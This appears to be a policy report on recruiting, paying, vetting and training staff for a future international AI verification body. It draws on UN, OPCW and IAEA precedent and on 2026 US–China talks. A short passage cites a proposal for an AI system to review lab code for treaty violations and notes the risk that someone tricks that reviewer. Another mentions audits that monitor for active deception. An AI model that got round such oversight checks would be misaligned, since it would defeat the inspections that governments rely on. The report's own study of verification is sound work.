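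A rising share price makes leaving more expensive. In April Anthropic arranged for investors to buy shares from its staff at $25.91. Mint assumed a price of $74 at the public sale when it calculated the founders' proceeds. If an engineer's unearned shares were worth $1 million at the April price, they would be worth about $2.9 million at $74, or $1.7 million after 40 per cent tax. Three years as a P-5 in Vienna would pay about $484,000 without promotion or step increases. The shares could fall, which would make a secure salary more attractive.

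Shares that employees have already earned make it easier to leave, since people keep them and can live on the proceeds. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion on paper at the end of June, and that employees could already exercise about half of them by value. Under the main rules, many holders can sell only up to 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading and another 35 per cent after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026.

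By 2027, many former and current lab employees may therefore be able to afford to work for a UN salary. Some will still own shares in a company they would inspect, and the body would have to resolve that conflict of interest before hiring them.

The labs can also change their terms to attract people. New employees of start-ups usually earn no shares until they have stayed a year, but OpenAI has dropped this rule, according to Walker's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*. The change makes it less risky to join OpenAI, though someone who leaves after eight months now keeps eight months' worth of shares.

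### What government institutes pay and whom they attract

The British government's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, competes for much the same people as an AI inspectorate would. Its job notice *Misuse Red Team*, which closed on 30 September 2026, offered research engineers and scientists between £65,000 and £145,000 across five levels of seniority. The team attacks the safeguards of frontier models to find weaknesses, which is close to what a model inspector would do.

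The institute's top salary of £145,000 is about $198,000 at the ICSC's exchange rate, roughly half the lowest salary for OpenAI's agent-safety researcher before counting shares. British tax and national insurance take about 39 per cent, leaving around $121,000. In Vienna, a new P-4, a middle grade at the UN, takes home $134,000, and a new P-5 takes home $161,000. The institute's pension contribution, worth about $29,500 a year at the top level, narrows the gap, but the UN also contributes to its staff's pensions.

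The institute has hired former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind despite its lower pay. This is the best evidence that a public body can recruit from the labs, but how strong it is depends on how many were hired and how senior they were. An employer advertising a job has a reason to mention its best-known recruits without giving numbers. These hires also don't show how many candidates turned the institute down or how many staff later left for a lab.

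The institute needed an exception from the British civil service's usual pay framework for digital specialists to pay even this much. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and a "technical allowance" adds £70,395, for a total of £145,000. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, a copy of an earlier notice, gives a base of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230. The base has since risen, but the allowance has fallen by the same amount, so the total has not changed. It has not kept pace with the market. Walker reports that pay for AI and machine-learning engineers at start-ups rose by more than 30 per cent in a year.

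The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, has less freedom over pay because it is part of the Department of Commerce and must follow civil service pay rules. The EU AI Office, which enforces European rules on advanced models, faces a similar constraint as part of the European Commission.

The ICSC caps average UN pay in New York at 117 per cent of the after-tax pay of comparable US federal officials, adjusted for differences in living costs. In February 2026 it raised New York pay to keep up with prices, but withheld part of the increase to stay under the cap. As a rough comparison, the UN can therefore offer a little more than CAISI if CAISI pays ordinary federal rates.

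Other public research bodies pay less still. In 2026 The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered £45,505 to £51,465 for a researcher in offensive security, the study of how attackers break into systems. That is $62,000 to $70,000 before tax, while a new P-3 in Vienna receives $111,000 tax free. The institute offered £82,500, about $113,000 before tax, for a more senior national security post.

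A public body could lose some of these candidates if it hires slowly. In a 2025 notice, *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)*, the IAEA told applicants that the training course would run from March to August 2026. A nuclear engineer may be willing to wait that long because few other employers do safeguards work, but a machine-learning engineer with an offer from a lab probably won't. The AI Security Institute's selection process can also involve six stages, including a research interview and a technical test, and every recruit must then pass a security check.

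### The argument that labs will always outbid

A pessimist could argue as follows:

1. The labs and the verification body need the same people.
2. The labs can afford to outbid any public employer.
3. People with these skills take the job that pays most.
4. The body cannot do its work without them.

If all four claims are true, the body will fail to staff its hardest work. The second is clearly true, but the other three are only partly true.

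Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6 million over the 12 months before its filing, according to Mint. Doubling a $500,000 salary to keep a good engineer would cost less than a tenth of that. The company would not need to raise its offers to compete with an inspectorate, because its ordinary offers are already higher than the inspectorate's.

It is less clear that a frontier lab would bid specially for inspectors. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, a net increase of more than 200 a month. The middle case requires 150 specialists, fewer than Anthropic added in an average month. Losing them would hurt if they all came from one small team, but it would be a minor loss if they left several companies over several years.

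The labs' need for engineers could also fall. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 filing as a plan to have AI improve itself (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). If that worked, labs might need fewer engineers, and more of them would be looking for jobs. But Anthropic's staff has grown more than fivefold while Claude has taken over the coding, so an inspectorate should not count on having more candidates.

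#### How far the two groups overlap

Most inspectors would come from outside the labs. In the middle case, 150 of the 872 inspectors in the wider agreement (17 per cent) are scarce specialists. For an agreement limited to counting chips, the figure is 20 out of 222 (9 per cent). The rest are mainly technicians, electrical and network engineers, auditors and interviewers, who work for many kinds of employers.

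The pessimist can reply that the few inspectors who have trained a large model matter most. Without them, a corps with all its technicians could still collect evidence that it did not understand.

Some of these specialists could come from universities and public institutes instead of labs. The Turing Institute's salaries suggest that UN pay would attract them, and they have no unvested shares to give up. But they are less likely to have experience with large training runs, since few universities have enough chips to train a frontier model. A researcher who has never run a training job on thousands of chips may not know which irregularities are normal. If each experienced specialist supervised one capable newcomer, as suggested in the previous section, the body would need only about 75 people from the labs.

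Hardware specialists could also come from chip manufacturers. UN pay would probably appeal most to engineers from countries with lower salaries, as at the OPCW in 1997. But the labs have begun to recruit hardware specialists too. OpenAI's hardware job notices include one for an architect who would work directly with chip designers and factories.

A nationality rule could shrink this supply. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows only citizens of member states to serve as inspectors. Taiwan is not a UN member and might be unable to join an AI agreement. If it could not join and the agreement copied this rule, the body could not hire Taiwanese engineers from the chipmaker TSMC, the company with the most relevant experience. Negotiators could avoid this by writing an exception for specialists into the agreement.

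#### Reasons to accept lower pay

The former lab employees at the AI Security Institute show that some people do not take the highest offer. The institute attracts them with things a lab cannot easily provide. In its notice, it promises direct influence on how governments handle AI, freedom to choose research without pressure to sell products, and opportunities to publish. It also gives staff early access to models from several companies, while lab employees mostly see their own lab's models.

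An inspectorate could match only some of these attractions. Its findings might determine whether a government had broken a treaty, which is more influence than most researchers have. Its inspectors would see inside several companies. But they would have to keep what they saw secret, so they could publish little of it, and much of their work would follow fixed procedures. Someone who left a lab for research freedom might prefer the AI Security Institute even at a lower salary.

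Concern about AI could be a stronger motive. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". If all of them had the right skills, about one in seven would have to become an inspector to fill the middle case, and one in 28 to fill the low case of 40 specialists.

The letter is weak evidence that lab employees would become inspectors. Most people gave up nothing by signing it, whereas an inspector might give up more than a million dollars in shares and move a family to Vienna. Some signatories will have worked in sales, law or administration. An employee who wants the industry to slow down may also believe that the best way to achieve that is to stay in a lab. The more than 1,100 signatures show that many people inside the companies care about the issue, which gives a recruiter somewhere to start, but they are little help in estimating how many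 would apply.

A better test would be for a preparatory commission to advertise a few specialist posts early and record how many qualified people applied, how many accepted an offer and what those who declined earned. The OPCW's commission learned this way that it had plenty of chemical engineers but too few munitions specialists. Governments would learn more about motives from even 20 vacancies than from the letter.

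#### Whether the body could start without them

A new body could start counting chips with a handful of hardware specialists while it recruited code reviewers. Governments could also set a higher threshold for reviewing training runs until enough reviewers were in place. Both measures would leave gaps that a cheating state could use, so they are temporary. But a shortage of specialists need not stop the whole inspectorate, since most inspectors could work before the last specialist arrived.

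### Evaluators and auditors as rival employers

Besides the labs, a verification body would compete for model evaluators with the government institutes and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and from 2028 Illinois will require audits of AI developers.

These jobs may appeal to the same people as an inspectorate, because they let people check the labs without working for one. They also avoid many of the UN's drawbacks. An evaluator in San Francisco doesn't have to move abroad, wait for governments to accept their nationality, or leave when a tenure limit expires. A private auditor can also charge the lab a fee and pay its staff accordingly.

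The number of posts is uncertain. If, for example, six companies each took ten embedded evaluators, the 60 posts would equal 40 per cent of the specialists in the middle case, and auditors would add to the total. If the pool contains about 5,000 people, an extra 60 or 100 posts would not exhaust it, but they could absorb many of the people who have the skills and want to work in oversight. Nobody knows how large that smaller group is.

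Anthropic's promise to accept embedded evaluators looks fairly firm. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the company will do this on its own but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. So demand for evaluators could rise even if governments never agree on a treaty.

Over a few years, rival employers could also help an inspectorate by training people it could later hire. The IAEA's first inspectors likewise learned from Americans who were already doing the job. By 2028, an AI verification body might find dozens of people who had spent a year or two checking a lab from the inside. Without these employers, its first evaluators would have to work out most of the job for themselves.

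A new body could therefore put evaluators on a roster for a few weeks of inspections each year instead of hiring them away from their employers. This would work best for evaluators at non-profits and public institutes. An auditor whose firm earns fees from a lab would have a reason not to upset the lab.

### Special pay for specialists

The British technical allowance is a useful model because it keeps the ordinary pay scale unchanged and adds money only for rare skills. At the institute's top level, the allowance equals 94 per cent of base salary. If a UN body added the same percentage to a new P-5's base salary of $103,165, the specialist would receive another $97,000. Total pay in Vienna would rise to about $259,000 tax free, which is within the range of $228,000 to $300,000 that OpenAI's agent-safety researcher would keep after 40 per cent tax.

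The allowance would cost about $15 million a year for 150 specialists, or 2.4 per cent of the wider agreement's annual budget of $600 million in the middle case. Compensating each specialist for OpenAI's average stock award would cost about $135 million a year after tax, a little over a fifth of that budget. No government is likely to approve that much for international officials, and the labs could raise their offers in response. An allowance that matched salaries but ignored shares would be much easier to defend.

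Other staff would still object. An under-secretary-general, the highest grade on the UN scale, would earn about $271,000 in Vienna. A new P-5 with the allowance would earn almost as much, and one at the top of the grade would earn more. Governments with low civil service salaries might also ask why they should pay an engineer several times what they pay a minister.

The UN common system would be slow to allow an exception. The current review of UN pay has involved working groups since early 2024, according to *UN Pay and Benefits Review Reaches Next Stage*, a report by the Federation of International Civil Servants' Associations (FICSA). FICSA's *ICSC agrees on the changes it will recommend to the General Assembly* (2026) reports that the ICSC settled its recommendations in July 2026 and that the changes will take effect in July 2027 at the earliest. FICSA has also been resisting a proposal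 to reduce the margin between UN and American federal pay, so the pressure is towards lower pay.

For these reasons, governments should settle the allowance in the agreement that creates the body, or create the body outside the common system. They should also specify how the allowance will rise, because a special rate can easily fall behind, as the British institute's frozen maximum shows. If market pay rose by 30 per cent a year and the allowance stayed fixed, a salary that matched the labs' at the start would be 23 per cent below theirs after one year.

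### Short terms and loans

A shorter contract costs the recruit less. An engineer who earns $1 million a year in shares would lose about $1 million by leaving a lab for one year, and about $3 million by leaving for the IAEA's usual 36 months. Some people who would never accept a career in Vienna might accept a year or two there, particularly between jobs at two labs.

Short terms would also bring in recruits with current knowledge, an advantage the chemical and nuclear inspectorates could not expect. AI methods change so quickly that someone who left a lab six years ago may no longer recognize normal practice, so a tenure limit could do some good in this part of an AI inspectorate.

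Shorter contracts mean more recruiting and training. Filling 150 posts takes 50 new people a year if everyone stays for three years, 75 if they stay for two and 150 if they stay for one. If each needed six months of training, as new IAEA inspectors do, training would take up a sixth of a three-year contract but half of a one-year contract. Two years looks like a reasonable compromise for reviewers and evaluators, if the body gives them a course shorter than six months. A core of permanent staff would still have to keep the records and train newcomers.

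Borrowing staff would avoid the problem of UN pay, because the lender normally keeps paying their salaries. The AI Security Institute already accepts people on secondment. Universities and chip manufacturers could lend specialists for a year, and a government could pay for a cost-free expert at whatever salary its own rules allowed.

Borrowing employees from the labs would bring in the most current knowledge, and a company could let them keep accumulating shares while on loan. But an employee might read a competitor's training code and return to their own company a few months later. UNSCOM's experience suggests that even the suspicion of divided loyalty can damage an inspectorate. Lab employees on loan could help design tests and teach courses, but they should not inspect other companies.

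Government institutes are a safer source, but they have few people to spare. If the British institute lent ten good evaluators, it would have to replace them from the same market. It might still agree, because the evaluators would return with experience of models and data centres in other countries.

### A levy on the companies

A levy would make the companies that bid up salaries help pay for the inspectors. Anthropic earned $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint. A charge of 1.8 per cent of that sum would raise about $600 million, enough to fund the wider agreement's middle case for a year. The rate would be much lower if all the large AI developers and cloud companies paid the levy.

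Governments would need to fix the rate in the agreement and collect the money themselves. If companies paid the body directly, they could delay payment after an unfavourable report, and critics would say the inspectors worked for the companies. UNMOVIC had a better arrangement. It received a fixed share of Iraq's oil revenue, so Iraq paid for the inspections but did not control the budget. That worked because the UN already controlled the money from Iraq's oil sales, and no international body has similar control over AI companies' income.

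A levy also would not raise pay by itself. The technical allowances would cost only about $15 million a year, which the governments behind an AI agreement could afford without a levy. They would first have to agree to pay some inspectors almost as much as the organization's top officials.

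## Vetting, training and fielding a first AI inspectorate: possible schedules

If governments lent auditors and engineers to a new AI verification body, its first team could be counting chips about three and a half months after the agreement took effect. A permanent corps would need about 15 months. Both estimates add up the time earlier inspectorates took for each step. They assume that the United States and China would accept each other's inspectors, which is far from certain. The schedule depends heavily on vetting, because neither country would let foreigners near its model weights or chip designs without checking whether they might also be working for someone else.

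### Shares and promised jobs

An engineer who leaves Anthropic to become an inspector may keep shares in the company, which would create a conflict of interest even if the engineer inspected only other companies' sites. If the engineer reported a violation at OpenAI and governments halted a training run there, Anthropic's shares might rise. The body should therefore require recruits to sell their shares in every AI company. Until they do, they could teach or write procedures.

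Selling shares could take months because many Anthropic shareholders can sell only in stages. A trustee could take over the unsold shares, but inspectors would know what the trustee held until the trustee sold it.

Promised jobs are harder to discover, because a former manager can offer to take someone back without writing anything down. The body could bar inspectors, for six months after they leave, from working for any company they had inspected. On two-year terms, 75 of the 150 specialists in the middle case would leave each year. Paying them half of a starting P-5's salary during those six months would cost about $3 million a year (75 × $161,000 × ½ × ½). A two-year ban would be safer, but few engineers would accept it because their knowledge goes out of date so fast.

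### Access to weights and chip designs

A chemical weapons inspector leaves a factory with only notes and memories, but an inspector who copies a model's weights has the whole model. Inspectors should therefore test models on the developer's machines and never hold the weights themselves. Technicians who read serial numbers need less vetting than the few hardware specialists who compare a chip with its design, because only the specialists must see the design.

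Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that does not yet exist. An early agreement would therefore give inspectors the most access when the organization had the least experience vetting them.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests reducing what inspectors see by having an AI system read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only possible violations to them. The paper acknowledges that inspectors would have to confirm that the review happened every time and that nobody had tricked the AI reviewer. It also proposes placing full-time auditors inside the riskiest organizations, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. These auditors would learn far more than visiting inspectors, so they would need the strictest vetting.

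### Clearances and export controls

A security clearance shows that one government trusts someone with its secrets, so a rival government may hold it against the candidate. If an engineer has an American clearance, officials in Beijing may conclude that the engineer has worked on secret programmes and still has friends in them.

The body would need to run its own checks on candidates' finances, past employers and references, and have them sign a secrecy agreement like the OPCW's. The agreement should also say when the body will waive an inspector's legal immunity, since otherwise no court could punish a leak. Inspected states would run their own checks during designation. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows 30 days for this, which is short for investigating a stranger, and a state that runs out of time will probably refuse the inspector.

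Export controls could delay training. Under American rules, teaching a foreign citizen about controlled technology can count as an export to that person's country, even if the class is held in the United States. Teaching a Chinese trainee to find hidden circuits in an advanced chip might therefore require a licence.

The US Commerce Department also tightened its rules on 16 November 2026, further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An exercise in which Chinese trainees tested models on a rented American cluster might break such rules. Governments could exempt named trainees and a fixed curriculum, but they would have to do so before the course began.

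### Refusals by the United States and China

Suppose the 150 specialists are 60 Americans, 40 Chinese and 50 people from other countries. If each of the two governments refuses inspectors from the other country, and neither trusts the other's citizens to report on their own country, only the 50 people from elsewhere can inspect either one. The body would be paying 100 specialists who could not inspect the countries that matter most.

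The two governments could instead inspect each other directly. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found in *Who Watches?* that 58 of 61 verification mechanisms in two-country agreements relied on the parties' own inspectors. Americans would go to Chinese sites because they were American, so China would have no ground to refuse them over their nationality. But these inspectors openly serve their governments, and other countries would have to take their word for what they found.

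Mixed teams are a possible compromise. Scher and colleagues propose that an American and a Chinese inspector approve training runs together. Their draft treaty also gives both governments everything the international body learns, so the United States would gain little secrecy by refusing a Chinese inspector, because the Chinese government would receive the findings anyway. The United States could still worry about what the inspector noticed but left out of the report.

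China might also decline to supply people, as it did when UNSCOM wanted nuclear weapons experts.

### What the US–China dialogue has produced

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

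The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The public results after two months were a spoken understanding, an incident channel without named staff and a plan to compare testing methods. The presidents expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

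A recruiter would also struggle to work out which government office to contact. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither the American nor the Chinese government has put one institution clearly in charge of evaluating frontier models. The American process is voluntary and concentrates on cyber risks, while at least eight Chinese state bodies, including the army, have an interest in such evaluations.

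The planned exchange on testing could still help with staffing. American and Chinese evaluators who compared methods several times a year would get to know each other, much as Rolf Ekeus got to know UNSCOM's future experts in Geneva.

### A 14-week first course

The AI course below takes 14 weeks, compared with five at UNMOVIC and 20 at the OPCW, and supervised visits follow it.

| Part | Length | Content | Historical model |
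|---|---|---|---|
| Common training | 5 weeks | The agreement, inspectors' rights, secrecy, sampling, seals, interviewing, electrical safety | UNMOVIC's basic course |
| Specialist tracks | 6 weeks | Chips; power and networks; training runs and models; records and interviews | The OPCW's eight-week second module |
| Mock inspections | 3 weeks | Complete practice visits to a working data centre | The OPCW's five-week third module |
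| Supervised first visits | About 5 weeks | Four real inspections of six days each | The IAEA's early inspections in the United States |

The specialist training can be shorter than the OPCW's because inspectors don't have to practise with chemical weapons. The mock inspections can also be shorter, because data centres vary less than chemical plants do.

Hardware trainees would need to learn both American and Chinese equipment. According to Bessent, China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it can buy under licence while it tries to build its own. An inspector who had practised only on Nvidia servers could struggle to inspect a Chinese data centre.

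MIRI lists three tasks for visiting inspectors that would suit a mock inspection: counting chips, examining them for tampering and auditing the site's security. Trainers could remove 1 per cent of the chips, add a network cable faster than the rules allow, and give the trainees an AI training log that includes unexplained computation. People playing the operator's staff could offer one true and one false explanation for the log. A team that checked 230 chips would fail to detect that any were missing about one time in ten, so trainers should mark how the team chose its sample as well as whether it detected the removal.

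A public research supercomputer, such as Isambard-AI in Bristol or Alps in Lugano, would make a good first site because it has thousands of AI chips and fewer commercial secrets than a frontier lab. The United States and China would probably find it easier to accept Switzerland or Singapore as a host than each other.

Government AI institutes could teach the model track. The British and American institutes tested an Anthropic model together in 2024, and an international network of these institutes has held joint testing exercises. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that this network could eventually help lead to an international agency with inspectors. But its members test models with the developer's cooperation, so former IAEA or OPCW inspectors would have to teach trainees how to deal with a host who is hiding something.

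The first class would also have no experienced AI inspectors to supervise its first visits. The body could pair a former nuclear or chemical team leader with an AI specialist. It could also start at sites that governments volunteer, as the United States volunteered four reactors in 1962.

### Schedule 1: teams lent by governments

This schedule begins when the agreement takes effect and covers only chip counting, for which governments already employ suitable auditors, engineers and technicians.

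| Month | Step | Basis for the duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Governments settle inspectors' rights and choose people to lend | 41 days for UNSCOM's rights; the US Air Force had people at an Iraqi site 38 days after a request |
| 2–3 | States accept or refuse the named inspectors | 30 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| 3–4 | The inspectors take the common course | Five weeks at UNMOVIC |
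| 4 | First visit | 106 days in total |

If designation ran alongside the course, the total would fall to 76 days. Twenty-four people in six teams of four could then make about 25 visits in three months, under the assumptions used earlier for chip counting.

Settling the inspectors' rights is the slowest step and could take much longer than 41 days. Iraq had just lost a war when it accepted UNSCOM's terms, whereas the IAEA's members negotiated as equals and took 18 months to agree on their Inspectors' Document. If negotiating the AI inspectors' rights took as long, their first visit would come after about 20 months.

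Lending would also work less well for code reviewers, because no government can order a lab's engineer to Vienna the way an air force can order a bomb-disposal specialist to Bahrain.

### Schedule 2: trainees hired before entry into force

This schedule counts months from signature, and a preparatory commission does the work. It assumes that the last required state ratifies a year after signature and that the agreement takes effect 180 days later, the same waiting period as in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

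| Month | Step | Basis for the duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The commission adopts a budget | One month for the OPCW's commission |
| 2–11 | It designs the course, finds hosts and screens applicants | The OPCW's commission adopted its course 11 months after signature |
| 12 | The last required state ratifies | Assumption |
| 15 | The course begins | 73 days after the last ratification at the OPCW |
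| 18 | The course ends and the agreement takes effect | 14 weeks of training; 180 days' wait |
| 19–20 | States accept or refuse the inspectors | Up to two months under the convention |
| End of 20 | First visits | About 240 days after the last ratification, as at the OPCW |

Ratification is the slowest step and the hardest to predict. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than 45 months to get the 65 ratifications it needed, and at that rate the first AI visits would come after about 53 months. An AI agreement could require far fewer ratifications, because few countries have frontier labs or make advanced chips. But if both the United States and China had to ratify it, either could delay it indefinitely.

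The commission would risk training people it could not hire, as happened with the OPCW, where a sixth of the first class of trainees was ineligible when the treaty took effect. If American or Chinese trainees were ineligible, an AI body would lose many of its best specialists.

### Schedule 3: a permanent corps

In this case, the body starts recruiting only when the agreement takes effect.

| Month | Step | Basis for the duration |
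|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | The head plans the organization and governments approve the plan | Four months at UNMOVIC |
| 5–12 | The body advertises, interviews and vets | Almost eight months for the OPCW's second class |
| 12–15 | The first class trains while states consider the names | 14 weeks |
| 16 | First visits | About 15 months in total |
| 24–27 | The second class trains | A year after the first, as at the OPCW |

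Recruitment is the slowest step. To avoid losing AI engineers to other employers, the body would have to make offers within weeks, subject to vetting. Two classes the size of the OPCW's would provide about 226 people, enough for the middle estimate of 222 chip-counting inspectors. At one class a year, training the 872 inspectors for the wider agreement would take about eight years, even if nobody left.

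The best choice depends on whether the agreement needs ratification. If it takes effect immediately, lent teams are much faster than a permanent corps. If it takes effect 18 months after signature, lent teams that begin preparing only then will make their first visit about 21 months after signature, slightly later than trainees hired in advance. A permanent corps would make its first visit at about 33 months.

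The body could combine the methods by using teams lent by governments until its own staff were ready. If the agreement took effect immediately, the lent teams would have to cover about a year. If each group of 24 served for three months, governments would need to lend 96 people in all.

### The schedules and the pace of AI

How much these delays matter depends on how fast AI advances. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, although the company is still hiring quickly.

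*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a fast scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If governments reached an agreement at the start of that period, a permanent corps would have about three months left to inspect. Gan also tests a 36-month version.

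Plan A, a proposal from the same group, allows far more time. The United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029 and pause frontier development in 2035. At the OPCW's rate, an inspectorate could train five classes in those six years, or more than 500 people.

A pause would create its own deadline. Gan models two rivals that stop advancing their AI while their stock of chips keeps doubling every six months, which would let a cheat advance faster. At the start of the pause, the weaker country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader, but after two years it would need less than six. The leader would then have less time to discover the cheating and respond, so the pause would need more monitoring.

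In Gan's main example, the agreement remains worth keeping for 18.9 months, and for 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement is never worthwhile. Using lent teams would leave about 15 of the 18.9 months for inspections, while building a permanent corps would leave about four. The inputs are illustrative, so these figures are not forecasts. But because monitoring deters cheating, governments should have inspectors ready before a pause begins.

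### How fast inspectors' knowledge would age

If AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate, a code reviewer on a two-year contract would see one to four such changes, and an inspector who stayed for the OPCW's maximum of seven years would see three to 14.

In a corps that replaces people steadily, the average inspector is halfway through a term. If every specialist came straight from a lab, the average one would have been away for a year on two-year contracts and three and a half years on seven-year contracts. But longer terms also have an advantage, since Andersson Sundén and colleagues consider the OPCW's limit on length of service a cause of brain drain.

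If specialists needed two weeks of retraining after each major change, they would spend between one and four weeks a year on it. At four weeks each, 150 specialists would spend 600 working weeks a year on retraining, the equivalent of about 13 full-time people. The body would have to hire about 13 more people or accept fewer inspections.

Technicians could manage with less training, because counting methods and seals change slowly. A few days on each new generation of servers might be enough. Members of a roster would need at least a yearly course, because the evaluators among them could fall behind without noticing.

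Courses alone would not keep evaluators up to date, since the newest methods are often secret. Evaluators could also spend a month or two each year testing models at a government institute. Working at a lab would teach them more, but it would bring back the conflict of interest that vetting had removed.

### What governments could prepare now

Several proposals call for work on verification before any agreement exists. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and countries with AI institutes to build technical capacity together. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes an American government project to develop new verification technology and adapt existing methods, including on-site inspections. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes with companies and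 government institutes.

Preparing people would save a measurable amount of time:

- **A roster.** If governments had already trained and accepted its members, only the 41 days for settling inspectors' rights would remain in the first schedule. UNMOVIC, which had a roster, began inspecting 19 days after the Security Council approved its stronger powers.
- **A shared curriculum.** The OPCW's staff spent 570 working days developing a seven-week course. At that rate, a 14-week course would take 1,140 days, or about five people working for a year.
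- **Agreed job descriptions.** With these and a pay scale in hand, a permanent body could advertise in its first month instead of its fifth.
- **Joint exercises.** Officials would discover before a real inspection which rooms, records and answers a host was likely to refuse.

A roster would be cheap compared with the inspectorate. The OPCW paid almost $49,000 to train one person for 20 weeks in 1998. A five-week course at a quarter of that cost, doubled for inflation, would be about $25,000 per person, or $2.5 million for 100 people.

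Some groundwork has begun outside government. CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since 2019, and the two have published three reports on terminology. With agreed definitions, instructors would not have to explain two meanings of "incident" or "training run".

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI versions. Krawec thinks independent researchers could soon build a public database of news, company announcements and chip shipments without anyone's permission. IAEA analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day maintaining a similar database. Future inspectors could learn how to choose sites by doing such work. Krawec considers compulsory lists of data-centre hardware much less feasible for now, because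 they would need a central body with the power to demand them.

### Objections to preparing early

The American defence think tank NIPP (2026) argues that AI rules agreed with China would probably leave the United States worse off. It says China accepts the benefits of trade agreements and uses its power to block their enforcement. This is a serious objection to an agreement that relies on trust, but also a reason to have inspectors who can check compliance. The objection applies less to training American and allied inspectors, who could use the same skills to inspect labs in their own countries.

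Joint exercises carry a different risk, because each side would learn how the other looks for cheating. Governments could limit these exercises to methods already public, such as sampling serial numbers, and keep their more sensitive tests for separate national training.

Companies may resist even practice visits. American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* therefore leaves trial data-centre audits until the fifth phase of its plan. Waiting might win more cooperation from companies, but it would delay the exercises that would teach trainees the most. Governments could start without the AI labs by holding exercises at public supercomputers.

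Others doubt that a first corps could do the hardest work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes on-site inspections as possible now but labour-intensive. It cites a framework for AI audits whose highest level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and monitoring for active deception. The framework's creators call that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Early training should therefore focus on counting chips, while a smaller group develops the harder methods.

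The preparation might also be wasted. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an AI arms-control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, and President Trump says he opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology. Baker and colleagues argue, however, that a crisis can change governments' minds quickly, as the Cuban missile crisis did. Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments first oversee their own labs while preparing for an international corps. Under that plan, the people trained early would have useful work even without a treaty.
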